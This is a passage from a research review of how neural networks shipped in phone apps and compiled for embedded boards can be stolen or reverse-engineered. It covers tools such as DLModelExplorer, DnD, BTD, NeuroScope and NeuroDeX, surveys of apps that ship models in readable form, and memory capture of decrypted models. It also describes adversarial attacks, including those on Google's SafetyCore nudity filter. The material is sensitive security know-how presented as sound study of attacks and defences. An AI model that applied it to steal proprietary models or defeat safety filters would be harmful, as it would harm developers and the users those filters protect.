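A perfect score on these metrics does not prove that the attacker has a working copy. The metrics do not cover attributes or connections, so they fall short of Liu and colleagues' standard for a full recovery. Zhou and colleagues do not report comparing a rebuilt network's outputs with the original's. The study provides strong evidence that the disguise failed to hide weights and operator types, but weaker evidence that the tool could reproduce a complete network automatically.

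Song and colleagues later ran DLModelExplorer on six networks of their own: VGG11, MobileNetV2 and four versions of ResNet. The tool extracted 97.76% of the weights from networks disguised by ModelObfuscator, close to the original result. This result is useful confirmation because Zhou and colleagues had designed both the defence and the attack. But it covers only the weights, and four of the six networks share a basic design.

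### Which machine the attack ran on

Zhou and colleagues do not name the machine they used for the attack. They mention a Xiaomi 11 Pro phone and a workstation with an Intel processor, but only in the speed tests of DynaMO, the defence they proposed in response to their results.

The DLModelExplorer experiments very likely ran on a workstation, because the tool relies on Pin, which does not support Arm processors like the Xiaomi's. In its description of Pin, Intel mentions only Linux and Windows. Intel also listed Android as supported in a 2013 presentation, but only on devices with Intel-type processors. Song and colleagues ran their experiments on an Intel workstation.

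The study shows that someone who observes the runtime on a computer can recover the weights of networks designed for phones. Much of this should also apply to phones, because TensorFlow Lite uses the same model file on both and must use the same weights to compute the right answer. In the speed tests, the disguised networks ran normally on the Xiaomi phone. The success rates and the time of 5 to 20 minutes are for attacks on a computer. On a phone, an accelerator might run part of the network out of the observer's sight, and the app might have other protections. Zhou and colleagues took two networks from apps but do not describe attacking them inside those apps.

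### How far the results apply

All the experiments used TensorFlow Lite. Zhou and colleagues argue that their approach would suit other frameworks, since these are usually open-source too, but acknowledge that some might contain features it cannot handle. The public source code saved them a great deal of work because it showed how the runtime prepared weights and found the code for each operator. An attacker facing a manufacturer's private runtime would have to discover this first.

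DLModelExplorer can also identify only the operators it was built to recognise, which are three types with weights and a list of types without them. If a developer had invented a new operator, the tool could still record its inputs and outputs, but it would have no correct name to assign. The study contains no such case. The 98.39% identification rate shows that the tool could match disguised operators to known types, which is easier than working out an unfamiliar computation. It is therefore not a good estimate of the risk to a developer whose main secret is a new kind of operator.

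The networks were a narrow sample. Huang and colleagues note that research on the security of AI on phones has concentrated on images, especially image classification, and has largely neglected language. The ten networks and the six that Song and colleagues used fit this pattern. Neither study shows how well the method would work on a language model, which has different operators and may be many times larger.

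The attackers also knew the defence unusually well because they had designed it. The test is still fair, since ModelObfuscator's code is public and a good defence should withstand people who understand it. But the reported time covers only using the finished attack tool, not developing it.

Zhou and colleagues do not report testing the additional protection they recommended in 2023, disguising the code of the modified runtime. This might not have helped much, since general-purpose obfuscators did little to protect compiled networks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments used a different attack on a different kind of program, so they do not show how DLModelExplorer would have performed against disguised model files and a disguised runtime together.

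## Experiments on compiled networks and embedded boards

The attack on ModelObfuscator depended on TensorFlow Lite's public source code, which showed how the runtime handles each type of operator. A compiled network has no such runtime, and its machine code varies with the compiler and the chip. Researchers first tried to identify its operator functions mainly from the code. NeuroScope (2025) instead uses each function's input and output values, and NeuroDeX (2025) uses a language model to analyse the code.

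### Recognising operators by their machine code

In *Learning to Reverse DNNs from AI Programs Automatically*, Chen, Khanpour and colleagues (2022) built NNReverse, which gives an unknown function the operator type of its closest match in a collection of functions whose operators are known. They compiled public networks with TVM for four hardware platforms and trained a model to summarise each function's instructions and branching pattern as a list of numbers.

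NNReverse had an F1 score of 0.85 on functions from image networks and 0.70 on functions from text networks. (F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The text score may be lower partly because NNReverse had only about a ninth as many text examples to learn from. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt seven image networks with no loss of accuracy, but they picked networks whose functions closely matched the collection, so this doesn't show how often the method succeeds. NNReverse read the graph and the weights from separate files that TVM had produced, so it only had to recover the operator types.

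*DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) identifies operators by their mathematics instead of by similarity. It uses symbolic execution to derive a formula for each function, then looks for the same formula in a list of known operators. An operator's loops repeat one calculation at many positions, so DnD needs to follow each loop only once. The researchers tested it on 15 executables, made from three image networks with two compilers for up to three families of processor. DnD recovered the correct structure every time, and the recovered networks gave the same labels as the originals on all 10,000 test images. It also separated convolutions from the ReLUs that the compiler had fused with them.

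DnD uses static analysis, so its results show how much an attacker can learn from a compiled network without watching it run. The networks were fairly small, with 6,000 to 3.4 million weights. Wu and colleagues estimated that DnD could support 30 of 37 common networks, because it could produce formulas for 59 of the 70 operators in them. This estimate is weaker evidence than the 15 recoveries, because the researchers did not try to recover most of the 37 networks.

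Liu and colleagues' system, BTD (2023), added run-time observation. BTD first uses a trained classifier to label each function from its machine code. It then runs the network, records which arrays each function reads and writes, and connects two functions when one reads what the other wrote. It recovers the attributes and weights from further recordings.

Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 executables from eight versions of three compilers. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million weights. BTD recovered 59 executables correctly, and they considered three of the other six easy for an experienced user to repair. The test was demanding because they compiled each recovered network again and checked that it gave the same labels and confidence scores as the original. In one failure, the compiler had stored about 73,000 weights of a ResNet18 convolution in an unusual order, so BTD found the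 right numbers but put them in the wrong places.

### NeuroScope: recognising operators by their inputs and outputs

NeuroScope comes from a team that overlaps with DnD's. In 2022, the DnD researchers described their tool as compiler-independent, but by 2025 Wu and colleagues had criticised it for relying on code patterns specific to Glow and TVM. NeuroScope uses machine code only to find the operator functions and the arrays they work on. It then identifies each operator from the arrays' contents, which also makes it suitable for interpreted networks.

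One neural network determines the operator's type and others estimate its attributes. To train them, Wu and colleagues generated artificial examples. They repeatedly chose a type, picked random sizes, settings and weights, and calculated the output. This gave them 100,000 input-output pairs for each of 12 types, or 1.2 million in all, of which they used 80% for training. The types are addition, average pooling, concatenation, convolution, convolution fused with ReLU, fully connected, LSTM, max pooling, ReLU, RNN, softmax and transposition. (RNN and LSTM operators process sequences such as text.)

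NeuroScope correctly identified the type of 98.13% of the pairs it had not seen in training. Its accuracy was above 99% for most types but only about 91% for the two kinds of pooling, mainly because it confused them with each other. Without simple statistics such as the average value and the number of zeros, overall accuracy fell to 88.71%.

NeuroScope also found the right kernel width for 99.75% of convolutions. The input and output sizes often fit several widths, so NeuroScope must also have used the values in the arrays. However, all the test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, and the results might differ on real networks.

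Wu and colleagues tested NeuroScope on two boards, one from NXP and one from Texas Instruments (TI). They used two image classifiers, LeNet-5 and ResNet-18, and two small sequence networks, Char-RNN and LSTM-MNIST. They recorded 1,000 runs for each combination of network and board and divided them into 100 groups of ten. NeuroScope determined each operator type and attribute by majority vote within each group.

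| Network | Board | Correct operator types in single runs | Groups that gave the exact structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | NXP | 98.6% | 100 of 100 |
| ResNet-18 | NXP | 98.6% | 92 of 100 |
| LeNet-5 | TI | 97.4% | 100 of 100 |
| ResNet-18 | TI | 99.0% | 99 of 100 |
| Char-RNN | TI | 98.85% | 100 of 100 |
| LSTM-MNIST | TI | 96.26% | 100 of 100 |

All nine failures came from confusing average pooling with max pooling. The percentages come from repeated analyses of the same six set-ups, so they show that the method is consistent but are weak evidence of how well it would work on other networks.

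The 92% is also lower than the single-run results would suggest. NeuroScope recognised ResNet-18's average pooling on the NXP board in 85.9% of single runs. If the runs were grouped at random, a vote among ten of them should be wrong in fewer than 1% of groups, but it was wrong in 8%. The paper does not explain the difference.

Unlike DnD and BTD, NeuroScope does not recover weights. It also requires the network to run on the ordinary processor. The TI board has an accelerator, but the networks did not use it during the tests, so the results don't show that a network's structure can be recovered while an accelerator is running it. NeuroScope does not work with runtimes that cannot fall back on the ordinary processor, such as Nvidia's TensorRT on its Jetson boards.

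### A closed-source network

The researchers had installed the networks in these tests themselves and knew their structures. They also tried NeuroScope on a network they had not chosen, an image classifier supplied with the closed-source runtime of another NXP board. This is the closest the study came to a real attack on a vendor's network. NeuroScope found 58 operators, which Wu and colleagues describe as pairs of convolutions and ReLUs followed by average pooling and softmax. They concluded that the structure was identical to that of MobileNet v2, but acknowledged that they could not fully verify this without the original network.

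The recovered network seems unlikely to match MobileNet v2 exactly. Li and colleagues count 104 nodes in MobileNet v2, and fusion could explain only some of the difference. MobileNet v2 uses additions, which the description of the recovered network does not mention. It also uses depthwise convolutions and ReLU6, neither of which is among NeuroScope's 12 types. Some of its convolutions have 24 or 96 kernels, but the ranges Wu and colleagues assumed included only powers of two up to 256.

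The original MobileNet fits the description at least as well. It has 27 convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, and ends with average pooling, a fully connected operator and softmax, for a total of 57 operators. NeuroScope may well have identified the right family of networks, but the published evidence is not enough to tell which member it was.

### What the recovered network is worth to an attacker

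Wu and colleagues then tested whether knowing the structure helped with adversarial attacks on the same closed-source network. An attacker without the target's weights can develop altered images on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. The researchers compared two public networks as substitutes and trained both further on the target's outputs for 1,000 images. They chose MobileNet v2 because of NeuroScope's result, and ResNet-50 to represent the choice of an attacker who did not know the structure.

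| Limit on the change to each image (epsilon) | Target's accuracy, MobileNet v2 substitute | Target's accuracy, ResNet-50 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| 0.01 | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% | 49.9% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 35.6% |

The MobileNet v2 substitute worked better at every setting. Its advantage was under three percentage points for the smallest changes, which are the hardest to notice, and about 12 points for the larger ones.

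This result shows that a well-chosen substitute helps, but not that the attacker needs instrumentation to choose it. MobileNet v2 is so common on small devices that an attacker might have tried it anyway. A fairer test would have included several other substitutes an attacker would be likely to guess. The result also doesn't confirm that the target was MobileNet v2, since a substitute from the same family could have a similar advantage.

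Recovering the weights as well seems to help much more. In the DnD study, Wu and colleagues attacked a small ResNet that ran on an NXP board and normally classified 88.4% of images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% under an attack that did not use the recovered network and to 11.4% under one that did, with the same limit on changes to the images. Liu and colleagues report finding 151 times as many adversarial images in 20 minutes with networks recovered by BTD as without BTD.

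These experiments used different networks, images and attack methods, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable. Still, having the weights plausibly helps an attacker a lot, because an attacker with an exact copy of the network can calculate which changes to an image will cause errors, rather than relying on changes calculated on a substitute to carry over.

### NeuroDeX: reading the code with a language model

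NeuroDeX identifies operators from machine code without a classifier trained on particular compilers. Li and colleagues decompile each function and use a language model, GPT-4o, to choose the operator's type from a list of candidates. For networks compiled with TVM, the dimensions of the arrays narrow the list and are sometimes enough to identify the type. NeuroDeX also runs the network to analyse fused operators, find the connections between operators and collect the weights.

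Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 executables made from 12 image-processing networks. It identified 99.22% of operator types correctly for TVM and 97.62% for Glow, and it recovered attributes almost perfectly. After the researchers corrected the errors, the recovered networks almost always gave the same results as the executables. The exception was Inception v1 compiled with Glow, for which the labels agreed on 96.4% of images. The researchers attribute this mainly to a loss of numerical precision during compilation.

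The corrections matter because a few wrong operators can ruin a whole network. If a system identified each operator correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, about 63% of recovered networks with 100 operators would contain at least one error. NeuroDeX can repair some errors automatically, for example by comparing the recovered network's intermediate values with those of the executable. But half of the errors in type recognition fell into a mixed category that required someone to read the code, so the near-perfect final results depend partly on human expertise.

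The language model also occasionally got attributes wrong. For example, average pooling over a 13 × 13 window divides a sum by 169, so the compiled code multiplies by 0.00591716. The model gave the window's width as 17 instead of 13.

NeuroDeX's results differed greatly between language models, although Li and colleagues say it is not sensitive to the choice of model. On three test networks, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 always identified at least 93% of types. GPT-4o mini did reasonably well on TVM's code but identified only 31% to 37% of types in Glow's. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

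Eight of the 96 executables were quantised, meaning they stored weights as small whole numbers to save memory and time. Multiplying a stored number by a scale factor gives the approximate original weight, so with a factor of 0.02, a stored 37 represents 0.74. An attacker who reads the 37 from memory still needs the factor, which the compiler may have combined with other multiplications.

The recovered versions of these networks chose the same label as the executable for 72% of images on average, and the executable's label was among their top five for 86%. These figures measure agreement with the executable, not accuracy. Agreement on the first choice varied widely. It was as low as 26.4% when the compiler had used one scale for the whole network, and at least 73.0% when it had fitted separate scales to sample data.

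In the second case, Li and colleagues could not read all the factors from the program, so they estimated them by training on the executable's outputs for 5,000 images. The result combines observation with a query attack. For comparison, they trained all the weights of the correct graph from scratch on the same outputs. That network matched the executable on at most 0.6% of images. In this experiment, knowing the structure without the observed weights was of little use for making a working copy.

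### The dispute over BTD's accuracy

Liu and colleagues reported that BTD's classifier labelled between 98.15% and 100% of functions correctly, depending on the network and compiler. Li and colleagues found that 57.9% of the training data for TVM, and 18.3% of that for Glow, also appeared in the test data, so the classifier could have labelled those functions correctly by memorizing them.

However, Liu and colleagues say that they excluded the test networks from training. Both statements can be true, because different networks often contain the same operators. VGG16 and VGG19, for example, differ mainly in how many convolutions of each size they have. If a compiler turns identical operators into identical functions, the training data can exclude one of these networks and still contain many of its functions.

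This overlap matters less when the target network is made of common operators, because an attacker would benefit from the same overlap. For an unusual network, the attacker needs to know how well the classifier handles functions that were not in its training data, and the original test measures this poorly.

Li and colleagues removed the overlapping data, retrained the classifier and tested it again on six networks. It identified between 55% and 80% of functions on average, depending on the compiler version and optimisation level. In the worst case, an optimised MobileNet v2, it identified only 3%. NeuroDeX identified at least 86% of functions in each of the same executables.

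The overlap probably does not explain the whole drop, because the two teams may have scored the classifier differently. For each function, BTD gives a yes-or-no answer for every possible type, which makes 30 answers for TVM. If it chooses one wrong type instead of the right one, 28 of the 30 answers are still correct, so scoring the answers separately gives 93% for a misidentified function. Li and colleagues calculated both scores for the retrained classifier and found that, on average, 95% to 98% of its separate answers were correct, although it identified only 55% to 80% of functions correctly.

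Liu and colleagues say that they counted whole functions, but some of their figures are hard to reconcile with this. Their ResNet18 executables from TVM without optimisation contained 281 functions on average. One mistake among 281 functions gives an accuracy of 99.64%, yet they report 99.79% and 99.84% for two compiler versions. Either scoring the answers separately or averaging over several trained classifiers would explain these figures. If they scored the answers separately, the comparable fall is only from 98–100% to 95–98%.

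Removing the overlap also removed more than half of the TVM training data, which could itself have reduced accuracy. Separating these effects would require measuring how many whole functions the original classifier identified before the overlap was removed, then retraining it on an equally large set of new functions. Li and colleagues report neither test.

The disagreement is only about recognising operator types. Once Li and colleagues had corrected the types, BTD recovered all the attributes, and the rebuilt networks matched the executables. Their main remaining objection was that BTD took on average about 3 to 13 times as long as NeuroDeX, depending on the compiler settings. Zhong and colleagues also achieved a high recovery rate with an extended version of BTD, which suggests that the general approach is sound but does not show how well the original classifier works.

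### What the systems cover

The five systems have been tested on different kinds of networks, and a high score on one kind says little about another.

| System | Fused operators | Quantised networks | Networks running on an accelerator | Transformers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNReverse | Matches known examples | Not tested | Not tested | Individual functions only | Reads them from a separate file |
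| DnD | Separates convolution and ReLU | Not tested | Not supported | Not tested | Recovers them |
| BTD | Several combinations | Integer convolution and multiplication not supported | Not supported | Not tested in the original study | Recovers them |
| NeuroScope | Convolution with ReLU only | No separate results | Not supported | Not supported | Does not recover them |
| NeuroDeX | Widest range | Eight executables, with mixed results | Not tested | Not tested | Recovers them |

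DnD correctly separated fused convolutions and ReLUs, but Li and colleagues say that it does not effectively handle compiler optimisations. They are referring to a broader set of optimisations. With full optimisation, TVM can fuse a convolution with several multiplications and additions as well as a ReLU, and it can change the order in which weights are stored.

Wu and colleagues argue that optimisation should not defeat NeuroScope in principle, because it leaves the relation between inputs and outputs unchanged. But they did not test heavy optimisation, and they accept that it could make the operators and arrays harder to find. Even if NeuroScope found them, it could not correctly label a combination of operators outside its 12 types. The researchers estimate that adding an operator would take one or two days of work.

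Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that fusion and disguised operators in networks compiled with TVM defeat traditional recovery methods. Fusion alone does not stop newer methods such as NeuroDeX, which identified at least 97% of operator types in each of 12 networks compiled with full optimisation by a recent version of TVM. These networks were not deliberately disguised, so the result does not test the claim about disguised operators.

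Accelerators remain the largest gap in the evidence. DnD and BTD cannot analyse code for accelerators because suitable disassemblers are missing or incomplete. NeuroScope avoids this problem only when the network can run on the ordinary processor. Wu and colleagues suggest that a future system might monitor traffic between the processor and the accelerator, but they had not built one. None of these studies shows that the separate operators inside a block can be recovered while an accelerator is running it.

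The evidence on language models is also limited. Li and colleagues said in 2025 that they knew of no mature way to compile large language models into standalone executables for devices. The programs that run such models usually store the weights in separate files, so an attacker might not need a system like NeuroDeX to find them. Li and colleagues also point out that compilers break attention, the central computation in a transformer, into several simpler operators. A system might identify each operator correctly and still have trouble reassembling the original design. Of the tests described so far, only Zhong and colleagues' experiments with an extended BTD included whole transformers.

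NeuroDeX appears to be the most recent published system for recovering compiled networks. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026), which cites both DnD and NeuroScope, concerns defenses that disguise the floating-point arithmetic in compiled networks.

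## Observation of shipped apps and devices

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers had installed the network themselves and knew its structure. Someone who starts with an app from a store must first find out whether it contains a network, then get the app to run the network and find it in memory. Studies of shipped apps show how often researchers have managed this. Nearly all of these studies aimed to obtain or use a whole model at once, so they are weaker evidence about recovering a network operator by operator.

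### How many apps leave their models in plain form

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores for machine-learning libraries and model files, and found 1,468 apps (3%) that carried models. In 602 of these (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone could take them by unpacking the app. Encryption was less common on Google Play, where 26% of the apps with models used it, than in the Chinese stores, where 59% and 66% did.

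The researchers measured each file's entropy, the unpredictability of its bytes, to recognise encryption. Encrypted data looks random, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files also score high, so they ruled those out separately.

These counts are approximate. When Sun and colleagues tested their search on 438 apps with known contents, it missed 30 of the 219 that used machine learning, or 14%. (The paper gives 6.8%, which is 30 out of all 438.) The search also produces false alarms. In *DeMistify* (2024), Ren, Zuo and colleagues checked 152 apps that the search had labelled as using machine learning and found that 23 did not.

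Ren and colleagues also ran their own survey, starting from 427,471 free apps on Google Play in September 2021. Nayan and colleagues took about 210,000 apps dated 2020 or later from AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 63,121 Google Play apps, but only for TensorFlow Lite models.

| Survey | Apps collected | Models found | Share in plain form |
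|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 6,522 in 1,468 apps | 41% of apps, 65% of models |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 | 15,435 in 1,511 apps | 27% of apps, 61% of models |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 210,000 | about 16,500, of which 3,000 unique | 49% of models, 34% of unique models |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | 63,121 | 1,366 in 403 apps | 98% of models |

The percentages in the last column do not all measure the same thing. Sun and colleagues counted every unencrypted model as unprotected. Ren and colleagues counted a model as protected if it was in a custom format that common tools cannot read, and 37% of their models were. Only 2% were encrypted, so under Sun and colleagues' definition, 98% would have been unprotected. Huang, Zhang and colleagues looked for files with the usual TensorFlow Lite names, so they may have missed encrypted models with unusual names.

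Nayan and colleagues conclude that theft from unpacked apps has become easier since Sun and colleagues' study, and describe their figures as consistent with the earlier range of 34% to 76%. But that range refers to apps in each store, while their figures refer to models. The comparable earlier figure is 65% of models (4,254 of 6,522, although the paper prints 77%), which is higher than the 49% that Nayan and colleagues found. The two collections also came from different mixtures of stores. The yearly figures within Nayan and colleagues' collection are better evidence for a rise, because they all come from the same method.

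Many apps contain the same models. In Nayan and colleagues' collection, each unique model in plain form appeared about eight times on average, and each of the others about four times. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted model in 81 apps. It performed liveness detection, which checks that a real person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. An attacker can extract a shared model from whichever app is easiest to work with, so one developer's precautions do little if another developer is careless with the same model.

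### Why encryption in storage stops helping

Encryption protects a model in transit to the phone and in storage. But as with disguised model files, the app must restore the true weights before it runs the network, and the device's owner can then read them from ordinary memory. The attacker doesn't have to break the encryption or find the key, because the app holds or obtains the key and decrypts the model itself.

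The apps that Sun and colleagues examined did little to shorten this exposure. Of the 15 captured models the paper lists, 12 were still intact in memory after the app had finished using them, because the app had not erased them.

Adding layers of encryption did not protect the models either. One lending app encrypted each model, packed the results into an archive and encrypted the archive as well. Another app encrypted both its models and the code that ran them. In both cases the researchers found unencrypted models in memory. The developer of a malware detector left the model unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that it takes as input. Without this list, a thief would not know what to feed the model. The researchers recovered the list after the app decrypted it for its own use.

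Encrypting stored models still hinders large-scale theft. An attacker can automatically unpack thousands of apps and keep every readable model, but to get an encrypted model, someone usually has to install the app and use it until the network runs. Sun and colleagues allowed two hours per app for this. Encryption also adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte file in about 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone.

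Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. Two of the five knew about the weakness but said they had no practical way to protect their models. One of these two was waiting for suitable hardware.

### Capturing encrypted models from running apps

Three studies tried to capture encrypted models from the memory of running apps. Sun and colleagues built a tool on Frida, Nayan and colleagues reused it, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared Sun and colleagues' method with an extended version of their own method.

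| Study | Method | Attempts | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Their own | 82 apps | 18 (22%) |
| Nayan and colleagues | Sun and colleagues' | 10 models | 0 |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues' | 21 models | 7 (33%) |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | Extended | 21 models | 19 (90%) |

Sun and colleagues recovered decrypted models from 18 of the 82 apps (22%), but their result is better known as a percentage of the 29 apps in which they managed to make the network run. That percentage is 62%, although the paper gives 66%. The 62% better measures how well encryption in storage withstands observation, because the other 53 apps usually had no decrypted model to observe. The 22% is closer to the success rate the same researchers could expect on an app picked from their sample.

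The obstacles were often non-technical. Some apps required a phone number from a particular region, and many banking and lending apps required a local bank account before starting the network. An attacker who lives in the right country may have both and would probably do better than the researchers.

The sample was also not representative, because the researchers chose the Google Play apps at random but selected the Chinese ones for popularity and variety. They captured 11 of the 16 running models from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition software, but none of the three that used NCNN, a framework from Tencent. They calculate that the 18 captures affect 347 apps, about 40% of those with encrypted models, because these apps use the same models with the same protection. They did not repeat the capture in each app.

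#### Why the replication failed

Nayan and colleagues collected only 27 unique encrypted models in the two file formats that the tool supports. They picked ten at random and did not obtain a complete, usable model from any. Unfamiliarity with the tool probably doesn't explain this, since Ruimin Sun is an author of both papers.

The researchers ran into several of the same problems as Sun and colleagues. Some apps did not allow instrumentation, perhaps because of tamper checks. Others never started the neural network, and some required a foreign phone number or bank account. The researchers also had trouble telling where a model began and ended in memory. The tool looks for signs of known formats, so it becomes less useful as developers move to newer frameworks. Only about 7% of the models in the collection were pure TensorFlow.

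Nayan and colleagues do not report how many of the ten apps failed for each reason, so it is unclear whether the tool ever failed on a network that was actually running. Judging how well the apps were protected would require knowing this. The sample is also small. If each attempt had a 22% chance of success, as in Sun and colleagues' sample, all ten would still fail about 8% of the time. The replication is good evidence that this kind of capture takes a lot of work and depends on circumstances, but weak evidence that apps have become better protected.

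#### Incomplete captures

Huang, Zhang and colleagues wanted to protect models by letting app stores add a watermark, a hidden mark that helps prove ownership, to models in apps that developers had already submitted. This required a complete copy of each model, including the encrypted ones.

In a pilot study, the researchers found that Sun and colleagues' approach failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, for two reasons. Some captured models lacked part of their metadata, such as the description of their inputs and outputs or of how the app prepares images for the model. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption routine, and the memory where the researchers expected to find the decrypted model was empty. The extended method deals only with missing metadata, which it fills in from data that the app exchanges with the model at run time. The researchers attribute their remaining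 failures to unfamiliar decryption routines.

The researchers then loaded each model and ran it on random data to check that it was complete and usable. This test suits someone who wants to modify and reuse a model, but it is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants the structure, because a file can contain the whole graph and still lack a description of its inputs. The older method may therefore have exposed the structure of more than seven of the 21 models. With so few models, each one changes the result by almost five percentage points.

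### Using a network without taking it

DeMistify, by Ren and colleagues, locates the part of an app that runs the network and makes the app apply the network to inputs that the attacker supplies, so the attacker does not need to extract the model. The attacker also does not have to reach this part of the app through the app's own screens, which was the main difficulty in the studies of memory capture.

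This worked in 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 83%, on a Pixel 2 phone. The researchers started with 2,207 apps that seemed to contain networks and removed those that crashed, contained garbled code or offered no relevant service. The success rate therefore applies to apps already known to work.

Custom formats gave almost no protection against DeMistify. It succeeded in 92% of the apps that used them, because an app can always read its own format. It succeeded in 68% of the apps with plain models and in 45% of those with encrypted ones (38 of 85). The lower rate for encrypted models may not be due to encryption, because the app still decrypts its own model as usual, and developers who encrypt their models may also build their apps differently in other respects.

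An attacker who reuses a network in this way learns its answers but not its operators, attributes or weights. The main gain is unlimited queries, which a company can prevent when the network runs on its own server. Ren and colleagues used instrumentation to obtain the queries for a query attack on an app that estimates whether a person is smiling. They collected the network's answers for a set of face photographs, trained an imitation on them and used the imitation to design altered images. These images fooled the original network 11% of the time with 3,000 photographs and 42% of the time with 24,000.

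Some thieves only need to use the network. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies contained the same licence for a commercial model, and 12 companies shared one of these licences. The researchers consider illegal copying likely. At the time, one vendor charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

### What a captured file reveals

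A readable model file contains the whole graph, so anyone who captures it has the complete structure and doesn't need to work out each operator from its inputs and outputs. DLModelExplorer did that for networks with disguised files.

The choice of processor also matters less. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models used the phone's graphics chip. Using the chip can hide intermediate results from someone who watches the operators one at a time, but the app normally reads the model file into main memory before it sends any work to the chip.

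A captured file in an unfamiliar format reveals much less. Sun and colleagues list 15 models and give the format of three as unknown. They recognised such models by their size, which matched that of the encrypted file. The matching size is reasonable evidence that they had found the right data, but it does not identify any operators. They point out that an attacker could still use such a model as a black box.

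To learn the structure of such a model, an attacker would have to decode the format or observe the operators as they run. The researchers who surveyed shipped apps did not try to observe the operators. The closest thing to a field test of operator-by-operator recovery is NeuroScope's analysis of the closed-source classifier on an NXP board, but the NeuroScope researchers could not fully check their answer.

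#### SafetyCore

*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) describes a case in which static analysis was enough. Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service, in November 2024. It checks images for nudity on the phone itself so that Google Messages can blur them and warn the user. The researchers, who work for Skyld AI, studied one version on a Pixel 6.

The researchers found an ordinary TensorFlow Lite model among the files SafetyCore had downloaded. They mention that run-time tools can capture models that developers encrypt or load straight into memory, but they did not use such tools on SafetyCore. The case shows that even a large company may ship a security-related model in readable form. It does not show that instrumentation is needed to obtain that model, or how well SafetyCore would resist instrumentation.

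The file showed that the network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, has shortcut connections like those of ResNet and produces four scores, but not what the scores mean. The researchers therefore tested explicit and harmless pictures, and found that explicit ones raised some scores above 0.5. From this and the type of the final operator, they concluded that the network gives each image several independent labels.

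The model was quantised, but the file contained the scale factors and offsets needed to convert the stored numbers back into approximate weights. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between the original and their reconstruction. They then used the reconstruction to design small changes that made the filter misclassify images.

### What the 2026 reviews count and conclude

Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched a database of scientific publications for work from 2019 to 2025 on attacks and defences for AI on devices. They selected 61 studies, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences, although they mention 71 in their introduction. Four of the 17 attack studies concern model theft, compared with about half of the defence studies. Six concern adversarial attacks, for which the reviewers found no defence studies. They see this mismatch as an opportunity for future research.

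The proportions depend heavily on the search terms. The list of attack studies omits Sun and colleagues' survey, DnD and BTD, all of which are about stealing models, so theft probably accounts for more than a quarter of attack research. A count of papers also doesn't measure how often attacks happen or how much harm they do.

The review also lists results side by side that measure different things. It gives the effectiveness of the attack by Nayan and colleagues as 48.81%, but that is the share of models they found in plain form without running any app. The 82.73% it gives for DeMistify is the share of apps whose networks Ren and colleagues could reuse. Neither figure is a success rate for recovering operators from a running network.

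Huang, Zheng and colleagues conclude in their review that stealing models from phones remains "far from trivial", even though the models are stored there. They distinguish between reaching a model and recovering it, and name custom encryption and custom frameworks as the main obstacles to recovery. The failures in Nayan and colleagues' replication and the incomplete captures in *THEMIS* support this distinction. They are less careful about DeMistify, which they describe as a tool that both extracts and reuses models, although its 83% success rate applies only to reuse.

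These surveys contain little information about language models on phones. The apps that Ren and colleagues studied date from 2021, and Nayan and colleagues' yearly figures end in 2023. The apps that Sun and colleagues studied mostly used networks to recognise faces, documents and bank cards. Phones can now run much larger models, and Huang, Zheng and colleagues give the small versions of Google's Gemma 4 as an example.

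ArrowMatch is an attack on language models whose sensitive parts stay in a trusted execution environment and whose weights are disguised when processed outside it. The attack recovers the private weights by comparing the disguised ones with those of a public model. Although it recovers weights rather than operators, it is relevant because developers often fine-tune public models. Google publishes the Gemma models, for example, so a developer who fine-tunes one may only have the changes to its weights to protect.

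## Experiments on defences that change the computation

Encrypted and disguised model files fail against a device's owner because the app restores the developer's original values before it computes with them. Several later defences try to avoid restoring them, or to make the restored computation hard to recognise. DynaMO alters a network's weights so that later weights cancel the change. NeuroShield alters how a compiled network's code divides up the work. In tests, both made attacks much less successful, but nearly all the tests used attacks older than the defences.

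### How DynaMO scales weights

Zhou and colleagues proposed DynaMO in the same 2024 paper in which they broke their own earlier defence, ModelObfuscator. They first considered a simpler scheme, which multiplies an operator's weights by a secret number and has the next operator divide its input by that number. They rejected it because ordinary networks lack this division step, and an observer who notices it can read the secret number and work out the original weights.

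DynaMO has no separate step. It builds the division into the weights of a later operator, which then looks like any other. Suppose that a network receives the number 3 and has two operators, each with one weight and one bias (a constant added to the result). The weights are 2 and 4, the biases are 1 and 5, and the secret number is 0.5:

| | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| First operator | 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 | 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
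| Second operator | 7 × 4 + 5 = 33 | 3.5 × 8 + 5 = 33 |

Both versions give 33. Someone who watches the disguised version sees the weights 1 and 8 and the intermediate result 3.5. The original weights and the original 7 never appear in memory.

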